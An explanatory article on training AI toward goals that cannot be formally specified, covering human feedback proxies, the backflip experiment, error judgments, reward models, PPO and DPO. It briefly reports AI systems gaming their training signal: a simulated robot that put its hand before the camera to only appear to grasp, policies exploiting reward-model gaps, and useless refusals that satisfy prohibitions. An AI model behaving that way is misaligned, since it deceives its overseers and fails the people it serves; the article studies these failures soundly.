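# Using human judgments of model errors to train towards goals that cannot be formally specified

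## Why some training goals cannot be written as a formula

Learning from human feedback is a family of methods for training AI models towards goals that people can recognise but cannot write down exactly. A person judges a model's output to be wrong, or another attempt to be better, and the training process turns many such judgments into a score. Researchers first scaled up the approach on simulated robots and video games, and it is now a standard stage in training language models.

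A model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable values called parameters. All training changes these parameters little by little to increase a number. In chess, that number can come from the rules, which determine who won, but household tasks have no such rules. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where an engineer would have to compute success from the robot's sensor readings. A rough formula for doing so often produces behaviour that scores well but satisfies no one.

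The target is what the developer or user wants from the model, whether or not anyone can write it down. A proxy is a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of the target.

### Clicks, time and finished tasks

When the training goal is user satisfaction, a company that runs a video site or a chatbot has many proxies to choose from, because it can log almost everything its users do.

Clicks are the easiest signal to collect, but YouTube's undated account of its recommendation system describes how they can fail. Someone searching in 2011 for highlights of a Wimbledon match clicks on several videos, and each one shows a fan in a bedroom talking about the match instead of highlights. The system counted every click as a success. When YouTube added watch time to its signals in 2012, views immediately dropped by 20%.

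Time spent is also a flawed measure, because people spend time on things they regret. Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, described in September 2026 a viewer who stays with a video waiting for a payoff that never comes, according to PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*. The problem is worse for text, since a reader may spend a long time on an answer because it is good or because it makes no sense. Developers still use the measure. *SkillChain* (2026) describes a shopping assistant whose live tests record the average time on the page, the share of sessions in which the user scrolls to the end, and how many users return. But *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) found that satisfaction fell as conversations about programming got longer, typically because the first answer had missed what the user needed and the rest of the conversation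 went to correcting it. *Leveraging LLMs to Evaluate Usefulness of Document* (2025) compared several ways of predicting satisfaction in web search. The predictor that used only behaviour, such as mouse movements and time on the page, did worst, and adding judgments of how relevant or useful the documents were improved it.

Users can be satisfied with an agent that fails their task and dissatisfied with one that completes it, so task completion is not a reliable measure of satisfaction. In *GAUGE* (2026), a study of agents that carry out tasks for simulated users, a human panel rated conversations on a seven-point scale. Of the conversations that the panel rated as satisfied, 57.5% had failed the task, almost exactly the failure rate among all the conversations (57.3%). One transcript that the researchers had cut off mid-task scored zero for completion but still got 4.6 out of 7 from the panel.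 However, the panel was reading other people's conversations, and a customer whose own request had failed might have given lower ratings.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) looked at code changes by AI agents that had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. The projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them, even after an adjustment for noise in the maintainers' decisions. The result illustrates how often work can pass a test and still not be what its recipient wants. It is a poor guide to what agents can do now, because these agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after comments.

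### Fitting a formula to questionnaires

If no single measure is enough, perhaps a weighted mixture is. Researchers at AT&T tried this in 1997 for telephone systems that answer spoken requests. Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed the following score:

performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

Here κ measures task success, corrected for the successes that chance alone would produce. Each cᵢ is a quantity to be minimized, such as the number of utterances or the number of attempts to repair a misunderstanding. N converts every measure into standard deviations from its average, which makes seconds and utterances comparable. Users fill in a questionnaire after each call, and linear regression finds the weights α and wᵢ that best reproduce their answers.

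One worked example uses invented data on two train-timetable agents. The regression gave success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of −0.78. When correcting a misheard departure city, Agent A was 0.71 standard deviations above average in success but also 0.72 above average in repairs, so it scored 0.40 × 0.71 − 0.78 × 0.72 = −0.28. Agent B was 0.71 below average in success and 0.94 below average in repairs, so it scored 0.45. The formula ranks Agent B higher even though it gets the city wrong more often, because the imaginary users hated being asked again.

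In tests with real calls, the measures that predicted user satisfaction differed between systems. In *Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent*, Walker, Hindle and colleagues had twelve people fetch their email by phone in three sessions each and answer nine questions after every session. The callers finished the task in 33 of 36 sessions, so completion barely varied and could not explain differences in satisfaction. Speech recognition accuracy and the number of turns the user had to take together explained 42% of the variation in satisfaction. *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* found that the predictors for a train-timetable system were speech recognition, task success and elapsed time.

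*Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) describes a larger test of such a formula, with 544 dialogues from three systems. The regression explained about half the variation in satisfaction on dialogues that the researchers had kept out of the fitting. When they fitted it to novices and applied it to experienced users, it explained 4%. The method's inventors had warned against applying a fitted formula to other agents or tasks.

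The regression does yield a formula for satisfaction, but that formula summarizes what some people said about some calls, and it can contain only properties that an engineer thought to measure.

### The backflip

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips without using hand-picked properties. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) called the movement "simple to judge but challenging to specify". The method therefore relied on people's judgments of the movement instead of a formal specification.

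The robot began by moving at random. From time to time, a person watched two clips of its movements, each one to two seconds long, and chose the one closer to a backflip. The person could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them. A neural network learned to score the clips so that those people preferred tended to score higher, using the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula that links scores to choices. Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the robot's movements by trial and error to raise the predicted score. These movements supplied new clips, and the system showed the person the pairs for which predictions varied most across several copies of the scoring network.

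About 900 comparisons were enough. They took a person less than an hour, while the robot practiced for about 70 hours in simulation.

Members of the team also spent two hours writing a formula by hand. It multiplies the robot's backward roll by a factor that grows with its height and, slightly, with two other quantities. The robot does flip with this formula, though OpenAI called the result "a lot less elegant". Taken literally, "cannot be written as a formula" is therefore usually too strong. The team was able to write a formula for a backflip, but didn't manage to write one for a good backflip in those two hours.

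The researchers judged the backflip themselves, and knowing how the system worked might have made the task easier. But for most of the standard robot tasks in the same paper, contractors judged from a one- or two-sentence description of the goal, and 700 of their comparisons brought the robots nearly to the level of training on the true score. Atari games were harder, and 5,500 human comparisons gave mixed results. Later work needed fewer judgments for more difficult movements. *Preference Transformer* (2023) used 300 to teach Hopper a double backflip. A scoring network that looked at one moment at a time failed on that task because it could not count rotations, which a person watching can do easily.

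Even when a task has an official formula, people can prefer behavior that scores lower under it. In *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), five volunteers compared clips of a simulated robot arm opening a window, making 400 comparisons in all. Above each clip the screen showed its return, the total points it had earned under the benchmark's formula, which rewards a hand close to the handle and a handle close to its open position. In one example from the paper, most of the volunteers saw both returns and still preferred the clip with the lower one, because a movement that scores well can look clumsy or roundabout. With five people and one task, the study is only an illustration.

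### The parts of a present-day system

Developers train language models in much the same way. *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (2025) describes three stages. Developers first train the model to imitate answers that people have written. They then collect comparisons between pairs of the model's answers and train a scoring model on those comparisons. Last, they adjust the language model to raise the scores its answers receive. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), commercial developers rarely go through this process only once; they keep updating both the comparisons and the scoring model.

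The model being trained is called the policy because it is treated as a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs, such as a robot's movements or a chatbot's answers. The scoring model is called the reward model, and it can rate any output, including those no person has seen. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the reward as a hidden quantity that the developer infers from noisy choices by people who may want different things.

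In statistics, overfitting means fitting accidents of the training sample, which makes performance worse on new cases from the same source. With only 900 comparisons, a network could learn some quirk of those particular clips. Regularisation is a penalty or restriction that keeps a model simple or close to a starting point, whatever the target is. Christiano and colleagues regularised their reward model by penalising large parameter values. They set aside about 37% of the comparisons and tuned the penalty until the error on these was between 1.1 and 1.5 times the error on the training data.

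The policy has a restriction of its own, and it rests on the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far the trained policy has moved from its starting policy. If π(y) is the probability that the trained policy gives to an output y, and π₀(y) the probability under the starting policy, then

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

with the sum running over all possible outputs. Suppose a model can give only two answers, A and B, and starts by giving each half the time. If training shifts it to 90% A and 10% B, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If it gives A every time, the divergence is ln 2, about 0.69. A policy that has not changed has a divergence of zero.

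Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence, where the developer chooses β. If the reward model gives A one point and B none, and β is 1, the starting policy scores 0.5. The 90:10 policy scores slightly more, at 0.9 − 0.37 = 0.53. Always answering A scores 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, which is worse than not training. A smaller β would let the policy move further from the starting policy.

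### Five links between a wish and a trained model

Five steps connect what somebody wants to what the finished model does. The table shows them for the backflip and for video recommendations.

| Link | Backflip | Video recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A good backflip | Videos of value to the viewer |
| Rater's opinion | Which clip looks closer to a backflip | How worthwhile the video felt |
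| Recorded answer | Left, right or equal | One to five stars |
| Reward model | Network that scores clips | Model that predicts survey answers |
| Optimised policy | The robot's trained movements | The ranking that viewers see |

YouTube now supplements watch time with the measure in the right-hand column. It counts time as valued only if the viewer gave the video four or five stars in a survey. YouTube predicts the ratings of viewers who did not answer, and tests its predictions against real answers it has held back. The predictions are one of several signals used in the ranking.

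Any link can fail while the others hold, and a high final score is not enough to tell which one has failed. When the proxy improves, the target may improve, stay the same or get worse. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues for measuring which of these has happened rather than assuming that strong optimisation must end badly.

The target itself can be wrong. Someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube does not want to recommend it, so even a perfect measurement of satisfaction would not help.

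Raters can also misjudge what they see. In one of OpenAI's experiments, a robot trained to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The team fixed this by adding thick lines to the scene to help raters judge depth.

Even when a person's opinion is sound, the recorded answer may misrepresent it. Cao and colleagues asked their volunteers to avoid ties, so someone with no preference could be recorded as having one. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a tenth of all answers were random. For questionnaires, Deriu and colleagues cite evidence that users interpret the same item in different ways and that voluntary feedback is skewed towards conversations that went well.

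Accurate comparisons do not guarantee an accurate reward model. In a test on the video game Pong, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score, but gathered all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model captured only part of the game. Some of the resulting players learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and they kept the same volley going forever. A policy can also exploit such gaps so heavily that its score from the reward model rises while its real performance falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

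Finally, the policy may fail to learn from a score that is correct. In the driving game Enduro, players get points for overtaking other cars. An untrained policy that steers at random almost never overtakes, so it has little to learn from. Training on comparisons based on the true score did not solve this. Training on human comparisons worked better, because the raters gave credit even for catching up to another car.

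## What a judgment of error tells a learner

An error judgment is a person's statement that an output is wrong, worse than another, wrong in a specific place, or in need of a specific change. In arithmetic, anyone can check such a statement against the rules. There are no such rules for a backflip or a pasta recipe, so it is less clear what the person is claiming, or whether the claim could be mistaken.

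The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a shopper who walks around town with a list, followed by a detective who writes down everything the shopper buys. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, explains that if a list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects the list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. A rater's judgment works like the shopper's list, even if the rater never wrote a list, because the output has to change to fit what the rater wants. The reward model is more like the detective's list, because a developer who finds that its scores differ from the raters' judgments corrects the scores.

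Still, an output is not necessarily an error just because a rater wanted something different. *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments* discusses the idea that a word has meaning only if there is a difference between using it rightly and seeming to. If a rater's verdicts were correct simply because the rater gave them, "wrong" would only express displeasure. But most verdicts can be corrected. Someone may reject a recipe for leaving out the salt and then find the salt in step two. Rereading the recipe, getting a second opinion or cooking the dish can show that the first verdict was mistaken, even without a written standard.

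People can also form their standard while judging. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) reports a study of people grading the outputs of language models. They needed criteria to grade, but had to grade outputs to find out what their criteria were. The paper calls the resulting changes "criteria drift". At least one participant gave a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades. A learner that gives equal weight to a rater's first and fiftieth judgments may therefore mix two standards.

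### Four meanings of a thumbs-down

Suppose a chatbot supplies a pasta recipe and the user presses the thumbs-down button. The recipe may contain a false statement, such as that dried spaghetti cooks in one minute, which anyone can check by cooking some. It may ignore an instruction, such as a request for four servings, which anyone can check by comparing the recipe with the request. Or it may breach a shared norm by telling the cook to leave hot oil unattended. That norm applies even if the user never mentions it, and one user's opinion does not decide whether it exists.

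Or the recipe may go against a personal preference, such as a dislike of garlic. Here the user's judgment is final, and another user who loves garlic is not mistaken either. Kolbel's *Faultless disagreement* defends the view that two people can disagree on a matter of taste without either being at fault.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) describes a case that tests this division. A user asks for a pasta recipe, gets one, and only then says that it should be vegan. If the recipe contained parmesan, it was neither false nor contrary to any instruction, and most people do not expect pasta to be vegan unless someone asks, so the complaint expresses a personal wish. Once the user has stated the wish, it becomes an instruction, and a second recipe with parmesan would violate it. If the chatbot also labelled the second recipe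 vegan, it would be making a false statement.

Some people would say that a considerate cook asks about diets first. On that view, the first recipe did breach a norm, but the model should learn to ask about diets, not to leave out the cheese for everyone. Users also can't avoid the problem by stating every requirement in advance. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that models often guess unstated requirements correctly but inconsistently, and that putting all the requirements into one prompt made performance worse.

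The button records the same thing in all these cases. A developer who trained a general model on the vegan complaint would push it towards suggesting vegan pasta to everyone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore took complaints from real conversations and used a model to classify whether each one contained something to act on for all future users who ask the same question. The model accepted 47.9% of them. A human annotator checked 165 of these decisions, agreed with 86.1%, disagreed with 7.3% and lacked the knowledge to judge the rest. So about half of the complaints were unsuitable for training a general model, although some of them could still help a system learn about one user.

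Tastes also matter a great deal when users choose between answers. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analyzed 128,317 votes from Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers to their own prompt. They had a model score each answer for accuracy so they could separate accuracy from features such as length and tables. Accuracy mattered most on average, but users differed widely in how much weight they gave it and in which styles they liked. The researchers then simulated a system that picks among answers from ten models. Using a fitted formula, they predicted that its picks would beat the best single model 54% of the time if it considered only the prompt, and 65% of the time if it also considered the user's tastes.

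### The argument for error judgments

In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, a position paper with no new experiments, Cheng (2026) argues for asking people what is wrong instead of what is better. The general argument for error judgments has three premises: recognizing a failure is easier than defining success, a model can learn about other outputs from the failures people recognize, and avoiding those failures brings the model closer to the target.

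The backflip experiment supports the first premise, since its judges only had to look at the attempts. *Learning from Complementary Labels* (2017) similarly argues that when there are many categories, finding the right one for an item is laborious, but naming one that does not fit is easy. Cheng adds that errors are discrete and people can check them one at a time. For example, a false claim about the capital of Germany is false regardless of what else the answer contains.

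Omissions, such as a missing warning, are hard to notice because the reader has nothing to look at. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), which examined answers to questions about scholarly papers, found that subtle omissions could be as harmful as major ones because the answers seemed complete. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed answer keys that researchers had altered, and caught 71–86% of the wrong items added to a key but only 10–15% of the right items removed from it.

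Human reviewers may not have this weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an earlier study in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients. They caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the objective errors. But they missed most faults of both kinds, which is a different problem for the first premise. Recognizing failure can be easier than defining success and still be unreliable, so it is only weak evidence that an output is right when a rater reports no errors.

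Feedback is worth collecting only if the second premise holds, since nobody may ever ask for exactly the same recipe again. Cheng argues that errors are stable across contexts because a factual error is still wrong for another reader. This is plausible for false statements, but a recipe with cheese is wrong for the vegan user and fine for the next one. Models can also apply a correction too widely. *RLVF* (2024) found that existing methods of training on verbal feedback changed the model's answers to prompts where the feedback was irrelevant. A method that trains on both relevant and irrelevant prompts greatly reduced this problem, though the model followed the feedback slightly less well where it did apply.

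Models can also apply a correction too narrowly. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected corrections that users had given to coding agents, such as a request to clean up temporary files, and tested whether six models respected them in later tasks. With no record of the corrections, the models met 31.6% of the users' preferences. Access to all the corrections as plain text raised this to 55.0%. It reached 70.1% when each relevant correction became a rule that stated where it applied and how to check it, and a checker used the rule while the agent worked. The models' parameters stayed fixed, so these results do not show what training on the corrections would do.

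Cheng supports the third premise by arguing that prohibitions converge on acceptable answers. By definition, each prohibition removes some possible answers and never restores any, so those left after enough prohibitions should be roughly acceptable. This conclusion does not follow, because useless answers can remain. For example, "I can't help with recipes" is useless to someone who wants a recipe, but it passes prohibitions on cheese, false cooking times and dangerous advice. A developer could also prohibit unhelpful answers, but someone would then have to define "helpful", which was the original difficulty. Cheng accepts that prohibitions may not work for helpfulness, creativity and tone, and would keep preference learning for them.

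*IatroBench* (2026) measured something close to this failure in medical answers. A model judge scored the harm done by what each answer said and, separately, by what it left out. All six models tested did more harm by omission. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 for harmful content but 1.13 for harmful omissions. Training that penalized only harmful statements would have corrected little in GPT-5.2's answers.

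### How much information "wrong" carries

In information theory, a message that had probability p of arriving carries log₂(1/p) bits of information. The result of a fair coin toss therefore carries one bit, and a message that was almost certain carries almost none.

If exactly one of 16 drafts of a recipe is acceptable, and each is equally likely to be the one, any given draft has a 15/16 chance of being wrong. Learning that a particular draft is wrong therefore provides log₂(16/15), or about 0.09 bits, of information. Learning which draft is acceptable provides log₂(16) = 4 bits, about 43 times as much. A learner told only that drafts are wrong can still find the acceptable one by elimination, after fifteen rejections that together provide exactly 4 bits.

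The calculation assumes the drafts have nothing in common. Suppose instead that eight contain cheese and eight do not, and that the user will accept either all the drafts with cheese or all those without, with equal probability. A judgment of "wrong" on one draft with cheese then rules out all eight and provides log₂(2) = 1 bit, about eleven times as much as before. This works only if the learner already knows that cheese is what matters. If the drafts also differ in garlic and length, the learner cannot tell from "wrong" alone whether the cheese, the garlic or the length was the problem, which is one reason for training on marked or corrected errors.

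A trained language model also starts with expectations. Suppose it assigns a 60% probability to one draft being the acceptable one, 30% to a second, and 10% to the other fourteen combined. Judging the first draft wrong then provides log₂(1/0.4), or about 1.3 bits, of information and raises the second draft's probability from 30% to 75%.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on 7,500 mathematics problems by penalizing wrong answers without ever rewarding right ones. One of them, Qwen3-4B, then solved 94.0% of test problems at the first attempt, compared with 93.9% after a standard method that learns from both right and wrong answers. The penalty makes a wrong step less likely, and mostly raises the probability of alternatives that were already likely. A program decided which answers were correct,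 so the experiment shows what a model can learn from reliable judgments of error, but human judgments are noisier.

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, compared training on correct and wrong answers to school science questions. Training Mistral-7B on 6,615 correct answers raised its accuracy from 60% to 66%. They then trained a second copy on wrong answers and chose the option that the first copy rated likely and the second unlikely, which raised accuracy to 81%. In the steepest part of the rise, increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 percentage points.

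The model learned the most from near misses, such as "salt water" as the answer to the question of which substance is a compound. But even answers from an unrelated test, such as "is playing the piano", which cannot have taught the model any science, brought accuracy to 70%. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge and that the wrong answers helped bring it out. Their method can only choose among given answers, so the result may not apply to writing new ones.

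If telling a model that its answer is wrong works by bringing out what the model already knows, it should do little for a model that knows little. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that in domains where the model was weak, training only on wrong answers gave no noticeable improvement, and training only on right answers did better. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that training on only right or only wrong answers damaged reasoning, and that the benefits of training only on wrong answers were limited to certain models.

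Telling a model only that an answer is wrong can also help it revise the answer without any training. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took strong answers to hard questions and had a model plant one fault in each. In one example, a database command meant to delete inactive users now deleted all of them. The same model and a smaller one then tried to improve the answers. Without feedback, the larger model repaired 86.3% of the faults and the smaller one 49.2%. They repaired 89.7% and 59.5% when told only that something was wrong, and 95.6% and 80.8% when given an explanation of the fix. Compared with no feedback, being told only that something was wrong reduced the share of unrepaired faults by about a quarter for the larger model and a fifth for the smaller one, while the explanation reduced it by more than 60% for both.

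### Dimensions of feedback

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and describes feedback along nine dimensions. The table applies eight of them to the pasta recipe. The ninth, exclusivity, is whether the model gets any other feedback, which depends on the system.

| Dimension | Thumbs-down | "A is better than B" | "No cheese in my recipes" | A recipe the user writes |
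|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Evaluate | Evaluate | Describe | Instruct |
| Expression | Explicit | Explicit | Implicit | Explicit |
| Engagement | Proactive | Reactive | Proactive | Proactive |
| Relation to other outputs | Absolute | Relative | Absolute | Absolute |
| Content level | One instance | One instance | A feature | One instance |
| Actuality | Observed | Observed | Hypothetical | Hypothetical |
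| Granularity | Whole output | Whole output | All behavior | Whole output |
| Choice set | Two options | Two options | Two options | Practically infinite |

Metz and colleagues count ordinary language as implicit feedback because, unlike a button press, it has to be interpreted before a system can use it. Feedback is proactive if people give it unasked and reactive if they give it on request. People who press a button unasked tend to have strong opinions, so their votes do not represent everyone who read an answer.

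An absolute judgment evaluates one output on its own, and a relative judgment compares outputs. Preferring recipe A to recipe B doesn't show whether either is good. A vegan shown two recipes with cheese may prefer the shorter one even though they can't eat either. Arena lets its users reject both answers, and Fradkin and colleagues report that users did so in 15% of votes. Without that option, some of those users would have picked the less bad answer, and the data would show their preference but not that they found both answers bad.

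The content level distinguishes a verdict on one output from a rule about all of them. "No cheese in my recipes" covers every recipe the user will request, so a single sentence can replace many thumbs-downs. A rule also does more damage if its scope is wrong. For example, the same user may want cheese when cooking for a friend. Zhou and colleagues therefore store each lasting correction with its conditions and exceptions, and leave it inactive if its scope is unclear.

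### Showing success instead

Instead of judging the model's recipe, the user could write a good one for the model to imitate. Such a demonstration differs from a thumbs-down in intent, actuality and choice set. In the example of the 16 drafts, it supplies all 4 bits. But the rater must be able to perform the task. Someone who has never cooked can tell that the pasta is burnt but may not be able to write a good recipe, and the people who picked the better backflip probably couldn't have controlled the robot's joints to perform one. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback on generated text, describes the same trade-off across formats, with simple feedback often easier to collect but less informative.

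A demonstration also doesn't show where acceptable outputs end and unacceptable ones begin. From one vegan recipe with basil, a learner cannot tell whether the user wanted a dish without cheese or a dish with basil. In Hamdan and Yuret's experiment, training on correct answers made those answers more likely but barely lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones. Error judgments provide the missing information because they concern outputs the model produces, including mistakes that no demonstrator would have thought to warn against.

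However, judgments can only select among what the model produces. If none of the 16 drafts is acceptable, rejecting them all leaves the learner with nothing to copy. This is a good reason for developers of language models to begin with human-written answers and collect judgments once some of the model's own attempts are worth keeping.

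## Learning from comparisons and good-or-bad labels

A choice between two recipes carries, on average, at most one bit of information, so developers collect many thousands of choices and fit one model to all of them. This method, called preference learning, estimates scores or a policy from choices between outputs. It is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) still lists RLHF among the main techniques for adapting language models, alongside training on answers that a program can check.

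### From choices to scores

For each comparison, the developer stores the prompt and two answers written by the starting policy, one marked as the winner and the other as the loser. The reward model is often a copy of the starting policy with an extra layer that outputs one number for the whole answer, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

The Bradley–Terry model turns two scores, r₁ and r₂, into a probability:

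P(first answer chosen) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If the reward model gives the first answer 2 points and the second 1 point, the predicted chance that a rater chooses the first is σ(1), or 73%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. It is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the rater chooses the first answer and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if the rater chooses the second. Training changes the reward model's parameters to lower the average loss.

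A surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected one. In the example, each choice of the first answer widens the gap between the scores with a gradient of 0.27, and each choice of the second narrows it with a gradient of 0.73. If 73 of 100 raters choose the first answer, the gradients cancel and the gap stays at one point. If all 100 choose it, the gap grows until regularisation or the end of training stops it.

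Adding 10 to both scores, making them 12 and 11, gives the same 73% and the same losses, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. Developers therefore have to choose a zero point, for example by shifting all the scores so that they average zero.

The formula also makes a strong assumption about how choices fit together, which real raters may not satisfy. If A scores one point higher than B and B scores one point higher than C, A must score two points higher than C, so 88% of raters should prefer A to C.

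Lambert and Calandra report in *The Alignment Ceiling* that reward models typically agree with only 60–75% of the rater choices that developers keep out of training. Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement among the raters. If they split 73 to 27 on every pair, even a perfect reward model would predict only 73% of individual choices. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and plain mistakes explained fewer than a quarter of the disagreements. Most large public datasets don't show this disagreement, because they record one rater's choice or a single combined label.

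### The best policy for a given reward

Developers usually raise the policy's scores with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can move the policy. They add the KL penalty because the reward model was trained only on answers like those of the starting policy, so its scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from that starting point. The penalty also keeps the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

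In the earlier example, where only answer A earned a point and β was 1, moving from an even split to 90% A raised the total, reward minus penalty, from 0.5 to 0.53. An exact formula gives the best possible split:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends on its reward, then divides by the sum of the results, Z, so that the new probabilities add up to one. Here A gets 0.5 × e = 1.36 and B gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so Z is 1.86 and the best policy answers A 73% of the time. Its total is 0.62. With β at 0.5, the best policy would answer A 88% of the time.

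To see why this policy is the best one, rewrite the quantity that training maximises:

average reward − β · KL(π‖π₀) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π\*)

The term β · ln Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the total is highest when π equals π\*.

Nobody can compute Z for a chatbot, since it is a sum over every text the model could write. Reinforcement learning avoids computing Z by using trial and error. This is often unstable, and it is slow because the model has to keep writing new answers during training.

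### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train on the same comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward:

r(y) = β · ln( π\*(y) / π₀(y) ) + β · ln Z

The troublesome Z is still there, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels:

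r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β · ln( π\*(y₁) / π₀(y₁) ) − β · ln( π\*(y₂) / π₀(y₂) )

The two-answer example confirms this. The best policy gives A 73.1% and B 26.9%, and ln(0.731/0.5) − ln(0.269/0.5) = 0.38 + 0.62 = 1, which is the one-point difference in reward. Anyone who knows the starting policy and the best policy can recover the difference without seeing the scores.

DPO puts the policy in training, π, in the place of π\*. With w for the winner and l for the loser, the loss for one comparison becomes

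loss = −ln σ( β · ln( π(w) / π₀(w) ) − β · ln( π(l) / π₀(l) ) )

This is the same loss used to train the reward model, except that the scores are computed from the policy's own probabilities. At the start of training π equals π₀, so every predicted chance is 50% and every loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training then makes winners more likely and losers less likely, with the largest updates coming from pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. The developer needs only a fixed file of comparisons.

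The loss depends on how the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers change relative to each other, so it can fall even as the preferred answer becomes rarer. Suppose the starting policy gives each answer a probability of 10%, and training changes these to 5% for the preferred answer and 1% for the rejected one. With β at 1, the predicted chance that a rater picks the preferred answer rises from 50% to 83% and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.18, although the model now writes that answer half as often. The other 14 percentage points have moved to answers that no rater compared. In the two-stage method, the policy would have generated some of those answers during training and the reward model would have scored them.

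Another problem arises when every recorded choice favors the same answer. The loss then keeps falling as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of β, even though the KL penalty was supposed to prevent such extreme policies. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists a variant called identity preference optimisation as a remedy for this kind of overfitting.

Rafailov and colleagues first trained a small model to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so they could plot reward against KL divergence. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every divergence, even when PPO used the true reward. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's summaries did so 57% of the time. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. None of the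 models they trained had more than 6 billion parameters.

### With or without a reward model

Under the derivation, both methods are guaranteed to lead to the same policy only with unlimited data and models flexible enough to represent the ideal answer. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, analyzed cases where these conditions fail. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy cannot represent the ideal behavior, the two-stage method does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. DPO does better when the reward model is the more limited of the two, because it doesn't rely on that model's faulty scores.

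For the case of limited data, Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which only k of d features matter to raters. A reward model trained to rely on only a few features has an error proportional to about k · ln(d)/n after n comparisons, while DPO's error is proportional to at least d/n. With 10 relevant features out of 10,000, that is about 92/n against 10,000/n, ignoring constant factors. The task is artificial, but as with the backflip, what makes an output good may be much simpler than how to produce it. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) found evidence that this explains the benefit of a separate reward model, because a simple reward model narrows the search to policies that are best under some simple standard.

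DPO can also fall behind reinforcement learning when its comparisons leave out some possible answers. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) summarises a proof by Song and colleagues that DPO needs comparisons covering the full range of possible answers, whereas reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage. Developers can reduce the problem by repeating DPO on new pairs from the updated model. In its review of earlier work, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that this gives much stronger results than a single pass over old pairs.

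*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on human preferences about summaries of Reddit posts, then tested them on news articles. A model judge compared each output with a reference summary. The table shows how often the judge chose the output of the larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, over the reference. GRPO is a newer reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers.

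| Method | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% |

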